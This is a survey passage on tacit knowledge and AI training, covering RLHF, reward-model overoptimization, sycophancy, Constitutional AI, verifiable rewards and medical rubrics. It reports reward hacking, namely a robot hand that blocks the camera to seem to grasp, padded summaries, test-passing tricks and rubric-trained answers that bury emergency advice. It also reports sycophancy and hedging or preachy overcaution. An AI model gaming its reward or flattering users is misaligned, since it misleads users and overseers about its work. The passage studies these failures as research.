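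A machine can therefore learn part of a community's judgement from its verdicts alone, just as it can learn to sort chicks by sex from labels. But when physicists change their minds about what deserves attention, someone has to give the machine new verdicts.

Collins and Thorne expect models to become able to learn from speech, but consider this dangerous without the boundaries that experts keep around their discussions. They also doubt that listening would be enough. Collins has spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists, and by his own analysis he still lacks the general training in physics behind some of their judgements.

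In *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), Collins, Grote and colleagues gave chat models a collection of papers from viXra, a website that hosts fringe physics, and instructed the models to favour them. The models gave fluent answers that contradicted accepted physics. This is a good reason not to trust fluency, but a model that follows an instruction to ignore the consensus may still be able to recognise what the consensus is.

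Collins and Thorne also tested their claim that models fail when a question is new. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a car is in one of three boxes and goats are in the other two. The contestant picks box A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat. Switching to box B wins the car with probability 2/3. In April 2025, Collins and Thorne asked 20 models what a contestant should do if the survivors of an apocalypse played this game. All 20 recommended switching. Ten people who explained their answers all considered that a goat might now be worth more than a car. If it is, the contestant should keep box A, which holds a goat with probability 2/3.

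The comparison was not quite fair, because Collins and Thorne first explained the ordinary puzzle and its solution to the people, which made the apocalypse stand out as the only new element, but gave the models only the question. They also excluded four of the 14 human replies, two because they gave no reasons and two because they disputed the standard solution. They predict that models will get the puzzle right once people have discussed it online, so a later success would not count against their theory unless the test used a new puzzle each time.

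AI systems have since proved conjectures that no human had proved, so the proofs were not in the written record. Collins and Thorne had accepted that machines could contribute to fields with fixed, agreed rules, so their argument applies to questions where experts are still working out what counts as a good answer.

### Call centres and payrolls

Two workplace studies led by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson seem to conflict. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a business software company. The company gave some workers an AI assistant earlier than others, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who did not have it yet. The assistant, built on GPT-3, read the chat and suggested replies that the worker could use or ignore.

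Workers with the assistant resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers improved by about 30 per cent, while the best workers became only slightly faster and their quality fell a little. Workers with the assistant and two months in the job did as well as workers without it who had been there for more than six months.

The researchers think the assistant passed on what the best workers did. Its developers had trained it on past chats, with records of whether each problem was solved, how long that took and whether the worker was a top performer. Less skilled workers began to write more like skilled ones. Workers who had used the assistant also kept doing better during outages, so they had apparently learned something. Nobody had asked the top performers to explain their methods. The company only had to identify them and decide what counted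 as a successful chat.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which Brynjolfsson published with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen in August 2025, used payroll records for millions of American workers to compare employment across occupations according to how much of the work AI could do. After allowing for changes that affected a whole firm, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen since late 2022 by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed. The number of software developers of that age had fallen by nearly 20 per cent from its peak. Employment of older workers in the same occupations mostly held steady or grew.

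"Canaries in the Coal Mine?" suggests that AI first replaces codified knowledge, the book learning that young people bring from college, and is less able to replace the tips and tricks that come with experience. Yet the AI assistant in the call centre seemed to pass on just those tips and tricks.

The two sets of results are compatible, because one study measured how much each worker did and the other measured how many workers firms employed. If an assistant makes every new recruit 30 per cent more productive, 77 recruits can do the work of 100, so a company with no extra customers may hire fewer.

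The explanation about codified knowledge is harder to reconcile with the call-centre findings. The payroll study inferred differences in workers' knowledge from their age, without measuring that knowledge, but it is also cheaper for a firm not to hire a young worker than to dismiss an older one. The pattern persisted when the researchers left out technology firms, which had hired heavily during the pandemic, but this does not show what kind of knowledge AI was replacing.

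How well a model can learn a skill may depend more on whether practice leaves a record than on whether anyone has put the skill into words. Support workers type everything they do, thousands of times, and the company knows how each chat ended. An experienced manager's sense of when to postpone a difficult meeting leaves hardly any trace. Even if no one has ever put either skill into words, only the support workers' skill gives a model much to learn from.

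### Does the model itself have tacit knowledge?

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in a sense defined by the philosopher Martin Davies in 1990. Davies wanted something between a rule stored in so many words, as in Cyc, and behaviour that merely happens to fit a rule. He set three conditions:

1. The system's inputs and outputs have meanings.
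2. When several answers depend on the same fact, one internal mechanism helps to produce all of them.
3. Inputs about the same thing share a feature that engages this mechanism.

Suppose a network completes many different sentences about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". It might have memorised each sentence separately, or it might use one mechanism that links the tower to Paris. Both could produce the same answers, but altering the network would reveal the difference, because changing a shared mechanism affects all the answers, while changing one memorised sentence affects only that answer.

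Davies thought neural networks would fail the third condition, because the pattern of activity for a word such as "coffee" varies with its context. Budding replies that the patterns need not be identical. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She argues that this similarity is enough to send related inputs through the same mechanism.

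Budding's evidence comes from a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They located weights that seemed to hold a particular fact and changed them so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model usually gave the new location in answer to reworded questions too, and most unrelated facts stayed as they were. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. The edits did not always carry over, and other researchers found that changing different layers worked about as well, so the method may not have found where the model stores the fact.

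Loosening the third condition is reasonable, since the second matters most and experiments can test it. But this sense of "tacit" is very different from Polanyi's. Anyone can say where the Eiffel Tower is. The fact is tacit only in that nobody can read it directly from the weights, and Meng's team found a way to identify it. Budding notes that a network could also be tacit in a stronger sense, if it contained structures that no one could describe even in principle, but the experiment gives no evidence of such structures.

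### Putting learned skill back into words

A network that has learned a skill from experts' behaviour might be able to state what the experts could not. Cho and colleagues found that a tutoring guide GPT-4o drew from chats helped novices more than a procedure based on interviews with expert tutors. They also tried both on GPT-4o itself and marked its replies to pupils out of ten. Compared with having no guide, the experts' procedure raised its score by 0.47 points and the guide drawn from chats raised it by 0.72.

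Seeing the chats improved the guide GPT-4o wrote. Without them, its guide was about as good as the experts' procedure. Guides based on only one to three chats gave unreliable results, and the benefit of adding more eventually levelled off. A weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, could not produce a guide that helped.

However, general teaching tips from two university websites scored about as well overall as the guide from the chats. The guide scored 0.40 and 0.60 points higher than the two sets of tips on usefulness, but one set scored higher on caring. So other teachers had already written plenty of advice about warmth, which the interviews had given little prominence. The study supports the claim that experts leave things out when they explain themselves more than it supports the claim that nobody else had stated those things.

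In work published in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues at DeepMind tried to teach chess grandmasters some of what AlphaZero had learned by playing against itself. They looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguished its preferred lines of play from weaker ones. They kept those that were uncommon in human games and helped a less trained version of the network choose AlphaZero's moves. Four grandmasters tried puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions to similar puzzles, and then tried some new ones. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying its solutions than before. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

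The grandmasters learned from positions and moves, without a written rule for each idea. Polanyi's geology student learns what gneiss is in the same way. The result shows that people can learn something a machine has discovered before anyone has put it into words. The experiment did not test whether a written explanation would have worked as well. Cho and colleagues did test written guidance for tutoring, and it helped at once.

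### Are the valuable abilities the ones no rules capture?

Cheng concludes that a language model's valuable abilities are exactly the ones that no readable rules capture. But the argument relies on the weakness of the expert systems people happened to build. In 1990 someone could have argued the same way that no chess program would ever beat the world champion, because every program so far was weaker. Cheng also grants at one point that a thick enough manual could "in theory" cover every case, but later calls this impossible in principle.

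Even if no rules could describe the whole model, people might still be able to explain each of its valuable abilities separately. The tutoring guide, for example, captured enough of a valuable skill to help both novices and another run of the model.

The narrower claim, about rules short enough for people to use, is more plausible. Cheng cites a theorem that any explanation much simpler than a model must fail on some inputs. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 128 billion bits, about as much as 16,000 books of a million characters each. A shorter description might still cover every case that anyone cares about, so the model's size does not prove the claim.

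Spangher and colleagues provide better evidence because they tried to find the best written criteria they could. They used four automatic methods to propose criteria, such as whether a paper compares its results with appropriate alternatives. They then estimated how much they had missed, using a method related to one that ecologists use to count animals they have not caught. If the latest round of proposals improved the predictions by G, and a share μ of those proposals were new, the criteria still to be found should add at most about

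G × μ/(1 − μ)

plus an allowance for rare but important ones. If the last round added 2 points and a tenth of its proposals were new, this comes to about 0.2 points. By their estimate, written criteria could capture at least 85 per cent of people's shared preferences in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but as little as 61 per cent in the fields where they did worst.

These figures count against Cheng's claim that the valuable part is the part no one can state, since most of what people valued could be stated. But trained models picked up some of what people valued that the best available criteria missed. Applying the criteria also required a language model to read each text and judge whether its comparisons were "appropriate", so even the part that people could put into words depended on a system that had learned from examples what the words meant.

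## Training on human preferences, 2017 to 2026

A language model trained only to predict text often gives unhelpful answers. To make it helpful, people have to indicate which answers are good, and if Polanyi was right, they cannot fully say what makes an answer good. But they can often tell which of two answers is better, just as someone who has never danced can pick the better of two dancers. Training on such choices is machine learning's most direct response to Polanyi, because people use their tacit knowledge without having to explain it.

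Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used human comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The robot began with random movements. Every so often the program showed one of the researchers two clips of the robot, each a second or two long, and the researcher picked the one that looked more like a backflip. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright each time.

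The researchers also tried rewarding backflips with a formula. It appears in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) and multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that increases with the robot's height. So people could write a standard for backflips in one line, but writing it took two hours, longer than comparing clips. The researchers who had made the comparisons also judged the resulting flip less elegant than the one trained on them.

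"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) asked people to compare examples of a program's behavior instead of scoring them, because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. On eight simulated robot tasks, the researchers knew the true score but hid it from the program. About 700 comparisons per task trained the robots nearly as well as the true score did.

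### From choices to a score

This method is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of outputs, and researchers fit a reward model to their choices, then train the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. They need the reward model because training takes far more judgements than people could make. For example, the robot practised for about 70 hours of simulated time to learn its backflip.

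If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores rA and rB, it predicts people's choices with the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(rA − rB))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Suppose that 70 per cent of raters prefer A. Fitting the model means minimising the same cross-entropy loss as for labelled pictures:

loss = −0.7 ln P − 0.3 ln(1 − P)

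This is lowest when P is 0.7, which requires a gap between the scores of

rA − rB = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85

That number is all the model keeps of the raters' opinions about the pair. Suppose someone asks about a mole that has changed shape, and 70 per cent of raters prefer answer A because it is reassuring, while 30 per cent prefer B because it advises seeing a doctor. The number would be the same if the 70 per cent had preferred A because it was better written. As *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out, such labels record which answer people preferred but not why.

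Collecting more votes does not recover the reasons. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes a rater's choice as the product of three things:

gap = attention × difference in value + default

The default here is a habit, such as picking the longer answer when in doubt. A gap of 0.85 could mean that the answers differed in value by 0.85 and the raters were attentive, that they differed by 1.7 and the raters were half-attentive, or that they were equally good and the raters followed their habit. All three explanations predict the same votes, so collecting more votes or training a larger reward model cannot show which is correct.

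A single score can also hide disagreement. If three equal groups of raters rank three answers as ABC, BCA and CAB, two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, which predicts an even split on every pair.

### What people still had to write

Even in the robot experiments, the contractors who made most of the comparisons worked from written instructions. For one robot, they had to prefer the clip in which its "center", defined as the joint closest to the pointy end, moved further to the right. If the clips were roughly equal, they had to choose the one with the higher robot. On a task with a four-legged robot, training on human choices worked better than training on choices computed from the true score, apparently because the written instructions told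 the contractors to put standing upright first.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied the method to general requests with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers at a time. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many. Nobody had fully defined a good answer, but the researchers had made many decisions about what should count as one.

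The researchers first tested applicants for the job of judging the model's outputs, and favoured those who ranked outputs and flagged sensitive text much as the researchers did. Of the 19 contractors who later answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi. The researchers acknowledged that they had trained the model on the contractors' preferences and, through the instructions they gave the contractors, on their own.

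Those instructions changed during the project. The version for the final evaluation explained "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" with examples, such as not assuming that "football" means the American game. Raters usually had to put truthfulness and harmlessness before helpfulness. They could still prefer a much more helpful answer that was only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the request concerned something like medical advice or a loan application. In borderline cases, they had to pick the answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. The guidance ended with an instruction to use their best judgement, which Polanyi thought all written rules ultimately depend on.

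However, the contractors had put helpfulness first when producing the training data, so the reward model learned a different order of priorities from the one the researchers used to evaluate the result.

Instructions to raters could have unintended effects. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that too many unpredictable factors were involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because raters had been told to reward humility about what one knows, so they favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model learned to favour hedging too.

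Pairs of contractors agreed about which answer was better 72.6 per cent of the time. In a separate group, who had not taken the test or produced any training data, the figure was 77.3 per cent. Most training comparisons had only one rater, so it was impossible to tell from the data which answers people disagreed about. But the reward models had learned more than individual raters' quirks. They correctly predicted 69.6 per cent of the choices made by contractors whose data they had not been trained on, compared with 72.4 per cent for those whose data they had.

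This shows that the contractors shared preferences, but not that those preferences were sound. Like Goldberg's models of clinical psychologists, a reward model keeps the errors its raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that raters working under the same conditions may become biased in the same direction. Checking whether they agree would not reveal this bias, because it makes them agree.

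### Training too hard against the score

A reward model that predicts people's choices well can still be a poor guide once a system is trained to maximise its score. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and the trained models ended up writing ones of the maximum length. In the 2017 project, a robot meant to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. OpenAI solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth.

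Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how such training goes wrong. Human judgements were too expensive for the many runs they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, optimised a language model's answers against a smaller model's score, and then scored the results with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell.

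The simplest way to optimise is to have the language model write n answers and keep the one with the highest score. Statisticians can measure how far this shifts the answers from those the model would normally give:

d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Gao and colleagues found that the gain in the gold score closely followed

gain = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, values chosen only for illustration, the gains would be:

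| Answers to choose from (n) | Shift (d) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The fall comes from errors in the smaller model that favour a particular kind of answer, such as a long one, because training can produce more and more answers of that kind. Gao and colleagues showed that random errors, if independent and normally distributed, would make the gold score rise more slowly than the smaller model's score but never make it drop. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a simpler case, in which a reward model adds the same amount to every true score. That model still ranks the answers perfectly, and optimising against it does no harm.

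Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much more data should help. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the shift the trainers allow, measured as d², the best possible gain grows roughly as

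√(the smaller of ln M and K)

The formula fitted well in tests with a much larger gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It implies that trainers with more comparisons can safely optimise further, but only a little. Doubling the gain would mean multiplying ln M by four, which is the same as going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. A formula based on ln M without the square root fitted almost as well in several of the tests, so the exact shape is uncertain, but returns diminish steeply under both formulas.

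Changing the training method has not removed the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in language models trained on preferences without a separate reward model, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found another in training with written grading criteria. Collecting new comparisons as the system changes does help. In 2017, a program that received all its comparisons at the start of training sometimes learned to avoid losing points at the video game Pong but not to score any. But according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, each new round of feedback helps less than the last.

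The experiments with gold models treat the gold model's score as the truth, although that model is itself fitted to human choices. They measure how far a system drifts from what the gold model scores highly, but cannot detect mistakes in the gold model's scores.

### Sycophancy

People who rate answers can mistakenly prefer one because it agrees with them. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it endorses a user's mistaken belief instead of correcting it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, and said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

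Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, showed how training can turn a moderate bias among raters into a strong habit. Suppose a model agrees with a certain false belief in 20 per cent of its answers, so the odds of agreement are 1 to 4. If 70 per cent of raters prefer the answers that agree, the reward model scores those answers 0.85 higher. In the simplest case, training changes the odds to

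new odds = old odds × e^(0.85β)

where β is how strongly training favours high scores. With β = 1, the model agrees 37 per cent of the time. With β = 2 it agrees 58 per cent of the time, and with β = 5 about 95 per cent. The 30 per cent of raters who wanted a correction have almost no influence left. But if the model never agreed with the false belief to begin with, there would be nothing for this process to amplify.

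Reward models used in practice often side with the user. *One Bias After Another* (2026) took questions on which five of these models favoured the right answer, and tested them again with the user suggesting a wrong one. The models switched to the user's answer between 12 and 87 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the subject.

It is less clear that raters generally like being agreed with. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of human comparisons. They calculated how often the preferred answer endorsed the user's view more strongly than the other answer did, and subtracted how often it did so less strongly. The differences, in percentage points, were:

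| Collection | Who made the comparisons | All claims | Correct factual claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers choosing the more helpful answer | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public voting on a website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries, chosen to study diverse values | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

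In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, raters favoured agreement more strongly when the user was right about a fact, where agreeing is appropriate. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement most on invalid moral claims, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured disagreement on such claims. A language model did the grading, though it matched human graders on 92 per cent of a sample. The collections also covered different conversations, so the contrast cannot be attributed to the raters alone. Still, it suggests that sycophancy depends partly on whom researchers ask and what they ask them to do.

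Inappropriate agreement also has causes other than ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

The remedies for sycophancy require someone to define it explicitly. Shapira and colleagues derived a penalty for agreement that stops training from making sycophancy worse. To apply it, a developer has to specify what counts as agreeing and which beliefs are false. The developer cannot get that information from the raters' choices, because those choices produced the sycophancy.

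### What a choice reveals about a preference

When a rater picks a flattering answer, the rater may really want flattery or may have failed to notice that the answer was wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of watching what people do can settle questions like this. They treated behaviour as the result of what a person wants, R, and a "planner", p, which turns wants into actions:

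p(R) = behaviour

An observer sees only the right-hand side. Suppose a chess player usually plays well but sometimes leaves the queen undefended. At least four explanations fit:

| What the player wants | How that leads to the moves |
|---|---|
| To win | Usually picks good moves but sometimes blunders |
| To lose | Usually does the opposite of what would achieve this |
| To make exactly these moves | Always does what they want |
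| Nothing | Would make the same moves whatever they wanted |

Watching more games would not help, because each explanation can be extended to fit any further moves. Armstrong and Mindermann found that picking the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit the data equally well, does not help either. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The last two explanations need little more than a record of the moves. The sensible one also has to specify which mistakes people make and how serious they are, so it is probably longer. Its mirror image, in which the player wants to lose, is about the same length.

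The proof shows only that simplicity cannot separate an explanation from its mirror image. The claim that the sensible explanation is longer is a conjecture, supported by evidence that people differ in how they explain the same behaviour.

The preference formula assumes that raters choose the better answer more often than not, and that their mistakes are random and become rarer as the difference between the answers grows. If raters systematically make the same mistake, the reward model learns it as a preference. This happened with the robot hand, where raters thought a hand in front of the object was holding it and so seemed to prefer that position.

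Armstrong and Mindermann did not consider the problem hopeless. People regularly judge what others want and when they have made a mistake, and these judgements often agree. For example, nobody thinks that a chess player who is trying to win meant to lose the queen. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share some assumptions that do not come from observation alone, and hoped that a small number of these would be enough for a machine to make similar judgements.

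Researchers have found practical ways to supply such assumptions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes training a system on tasks where people's goals are already known, so that it learns how behaviour relates to goals and can apply this elsewhere. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two methods economists use. They fix part of the answer in advance, for example by assuming that a player who is serving wants to win the game, or they run experiments to see how people's choices change with their surroundings.

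For many purposes, nobody needs to know exactly what raters want. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that training on preferences can produce useful systems even though the comparisons only partly determine the underlying reward. For example, contractors who had produced none of InstructGPT's training data preferred it to GPT-3 about as often as those who had. Modest assumptions about raters' preferences are enough when most people would recognise a mistake once someone pointed it out, as with the robot hand. They are less helpful with flattery, because some raters may like it even when they recognise it, and somebody then has to decide whether that preference should count.

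### Narrower, but also moved

Comparisons ease the codification bottleneck considerably. Nobody had to describe how to do a backflip, or even how to score one, and a person with no knowledge of robotics could have made the same choices in an hour. For general advice, developers still have to codify some of the criteria for judging answers. OpenAI's researchers had to write down how to weigh truth against helpfulness, though they did not have to write the answers or a complete definition of a good one. Developers who want to prevent sycophancy also have to state which of their raters' preferences to overrule.

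Some of what raters need to know is hard to put into instructions. When Christiano and colleagues hired people to compare clips of video games, they gave them a line or two about each game and told them to play it for five minutes first, because short clips often make little sense to someone who has never played. To judge medical advice, raters need years of training and practice instead of five minutes of play. Without that background, they can compare how clear and kind two answers are, but they may not notice that the kinder one has missed a dangerous symptom.

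## The return of written standards: rubrics, principles and automatic checks, 2022 to 2026

Developers cannot afford to have a doctor compare every pair of medical answers that a model writes in training, but they can ask doctors once what a good answer needs, write it down, and have a program or another model do the grading. Written standards returned to training in this way between 2022 and 2026, first as general principles and later as automatic checks and rubrics (lists of weighted criteria for grading an answer).

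### Principles that a model applies

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) described how Anthropic trained a chat model to avoid harmful answers by using 16 short principles instead of people's judgments of which answers were harmful. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it about 183,000 requests designed to draw out harmful answers. When one user wanted to get into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then had the model criticise its answer using a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it. The new version advised against the idea because it would invade the neighbour's privacy. They repeated the criticism and rewriting four times for each request, then trained a new model on the rewritten answers.

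In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each request, and another model chose between them according to one of the principles. Bai and colleagues fitted a reward model to these choices and to about 135,000 human choices about helpfulness. The rest of the training was the same as with human feedback. Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human judgements of harm.

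Bai and colleagues argued that written principles are also easier to inspect, because nobody can summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of human choices. Principles are easier to correct too. When overtrained, the model became preachy and told people who asked harmful questions that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. Editing a sentence could not have fixed an earlier model's evasive answers, which it had learned to give because crowdworkers preferred them.

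Bai and colleagues could leave "harmful" undefined because their model had learned from text how people use the word, whereas the builders of MYCIN would have had to define it in terms that a program could test. Polanyi held that every rule needs a person who understands it, but in this case a model interpreted the rule.

The model applied the principles better than it explained them. Its criticisms of its own answers were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but its rewritten answers were usually less harmful. For large models, leaving out the criticism made no noticeable difference. The shoppers who chose between identical stockings were similarly poor at explaining their choices.

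*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that the designers put some of their own preferences into the principles by choosing fairly specific ones. It also mentions the reverse method, in which a language model extracts principles from people's choices between answers. GPT-4o similarly wrote a tutoring guide from chats.

### Checks that a computer can run

A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check. A program may compare the model's final answer with the known correct answer, run tests on the model's code, or pass a proof to a proof checker.

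Many developers turn these checks into training with a method called group relative policy optimisation. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each answer gets a reward r of 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails. The program then calculates

advantage = (r − average reward of the group)/standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the words in the right answers more likely and the words in the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

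In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a model called R1-Zero with rewards for correct answers and for following a set format. The model's score on a competition for strong American school students rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. DeepSeek had not shown it any chosen examples of good reasoning, although its initial training text must have contained many worked solutions.

A check on the final answer can miss bad reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work that adds written criteria to training on mathematics to penalise faulty steps that happen to end in the right number. Tests of code can also miss faults. If three tests check a sorting program, a model can pass them by storing the three sorted lists. Maintainers may still reject code that passes without this trick, and the benchmark FrontierCode tries to grade whether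 they would accept it.

### Proofs

A formal proof leaves far less room for such tricks. In a language such as Lean, a small program checks that every line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The newsletter Understanding AI reported the result in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was a Lean program, and the communities that maintain Lean and its main library certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

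Nobody had written down a method for finding this proof. If anyone could have, mathematicians would have used it long ago. The proof checker worked without one because it applies the same rules to every step, whether a person, a search program or a neural network suggested it. Similarly, someone who cannot sex chicks can check a chick sexer's judgment by waiting for the comb to grow.

People do still have to write the statement that the checker will test. Lean's main library puts the Riemann hypothesis roughly like this:

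if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is ½

Here ζ is the zeta function, which Bernhard Riemann used to study the primes. The function has no finite value at s = 1, but Lean requires a value for every input, so the library assigns an arbitrary one and the statement excludes s = 1. If someone wrote the wrong condition, the checker could accept a correct proof of a different theorem. Polanyi's point that somebody has to understand what the axioms assert therefore still applies, but only to a few lines that mathematicians can read and agree on, rather than to the whole proof.

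A proof checker also does not measure whether a theorem is worth proving. It would accept a valid proof that 48,271 × 90,533 = 4,370,118,443 just as it would accept one of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians judged the hypothesis important long before any machine worked on it, because it describes how evenly the primes are spread and because they had already proved many results that assume it is true. Rewarding a model only for valid proofs would not steer it towards important theorems over trivial ones, so someone has to choose the problems or find a way to score importance.

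### Rubrics

Most professional work has no equivalent of a proof checker. In May 2025 OpenAI published HealthBench, a test made up of 5,000 health conversations. Doctors wrote separate criteria for each conversation, such as a fact the answer should mention or a mistake it should avoid. A language model then checks which criteria an answer meets.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics of this kind for training. They had a language model write between 7 and 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. In one version of the method, a second model acts as judge and marks each criterion as met (c = 1) or not met (c = 0). The reward is the share of the total weight w that the answer has earned:

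reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ)/(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a common mistake 0.9. A verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion, such as a correct final answer.

In the version that worked best, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark. Gunjal and colleagues compared several ways of rewarding a small open model and tested the results on 1,000 HealthBench conversations they had kept out of training:

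| What the judge had in front of it during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A model could therefore write rubrics about as useful as human ones, provided it had seen a good answer. The reference answers stood in for expert guidance, so here too an expert could supply an example and a program could turn it into written criteria. The researchers got poor results when they applied one fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, to every question.

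Gunjal and colleagues also wanted criteria that a person or program could check one at a time without specialist knowledge. In effect, they were trying to break down good medical advice, a standard that takes judgment to apply, into a set of simple targets.

### Ten points for the worse answer

Suppose someone writes that their father has had chest pain spreading to his left arm for half an hour. An invented rubric for the reply might be:

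| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells them to call an ambulance now | 5 |
| Explains what to do while they wait | 3 |
| Mentions other possible causes of chest pain | 2 |

One answer scores 10 even though it opens with several paragraphs about strained muscles, indigestion and anxiety, then covers what to do while waiting, and mentions the ambulance only in its last sentence. Another starts with "Call an ambulance now", explains what to do until it arrives, and leaves out the other causes. Any doctor would prefer the second answer, although it scores 8.

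Training can exaggerate this difference. As rewards, the two scores are 1.0 and 0.8. If these are the only answers in the group, the average is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if the second answer had scored 0.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this happening in practice. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, scoring its answers by adding up points from medical rubrics. Its HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on criteria of the kind used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria that doctors had written and the researchers had kept out of training. Those criteria included whether the answer stated an emergency referral clearly. The trained model's answers were four times as long as before, and in one, the advice to call the emergency services first appeared after 2,165 characters. The model's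 reply to "My baby has a fever" was about 10,900 characters long and failed both of the doctors' criteria for it.

The researchers could predict the problem by editing the untrained model's answers and recalculating the reward. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Recommending an unnecessary and risky test did not lower the reward, because no criterion forbade it.

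Language models, not doctors, judged whether the answers met the criteria. But two different models given no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in about 66 and 94 per cent of comparisons. Both strongly preferred the trained model's answers in creative and other writing, so training on rubrics does not always have this effect.

These results also make the gains in *Rubrics as Rewards* harder to interpret, because Gunjal and colleagues measured them largely with the kind of HealthBench score that can rise while answers get worse. The models also improved on a multiple-choice science test, which is better evidence that they learned more than how to satisfy rubrics.

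### Does another criterion repair it?

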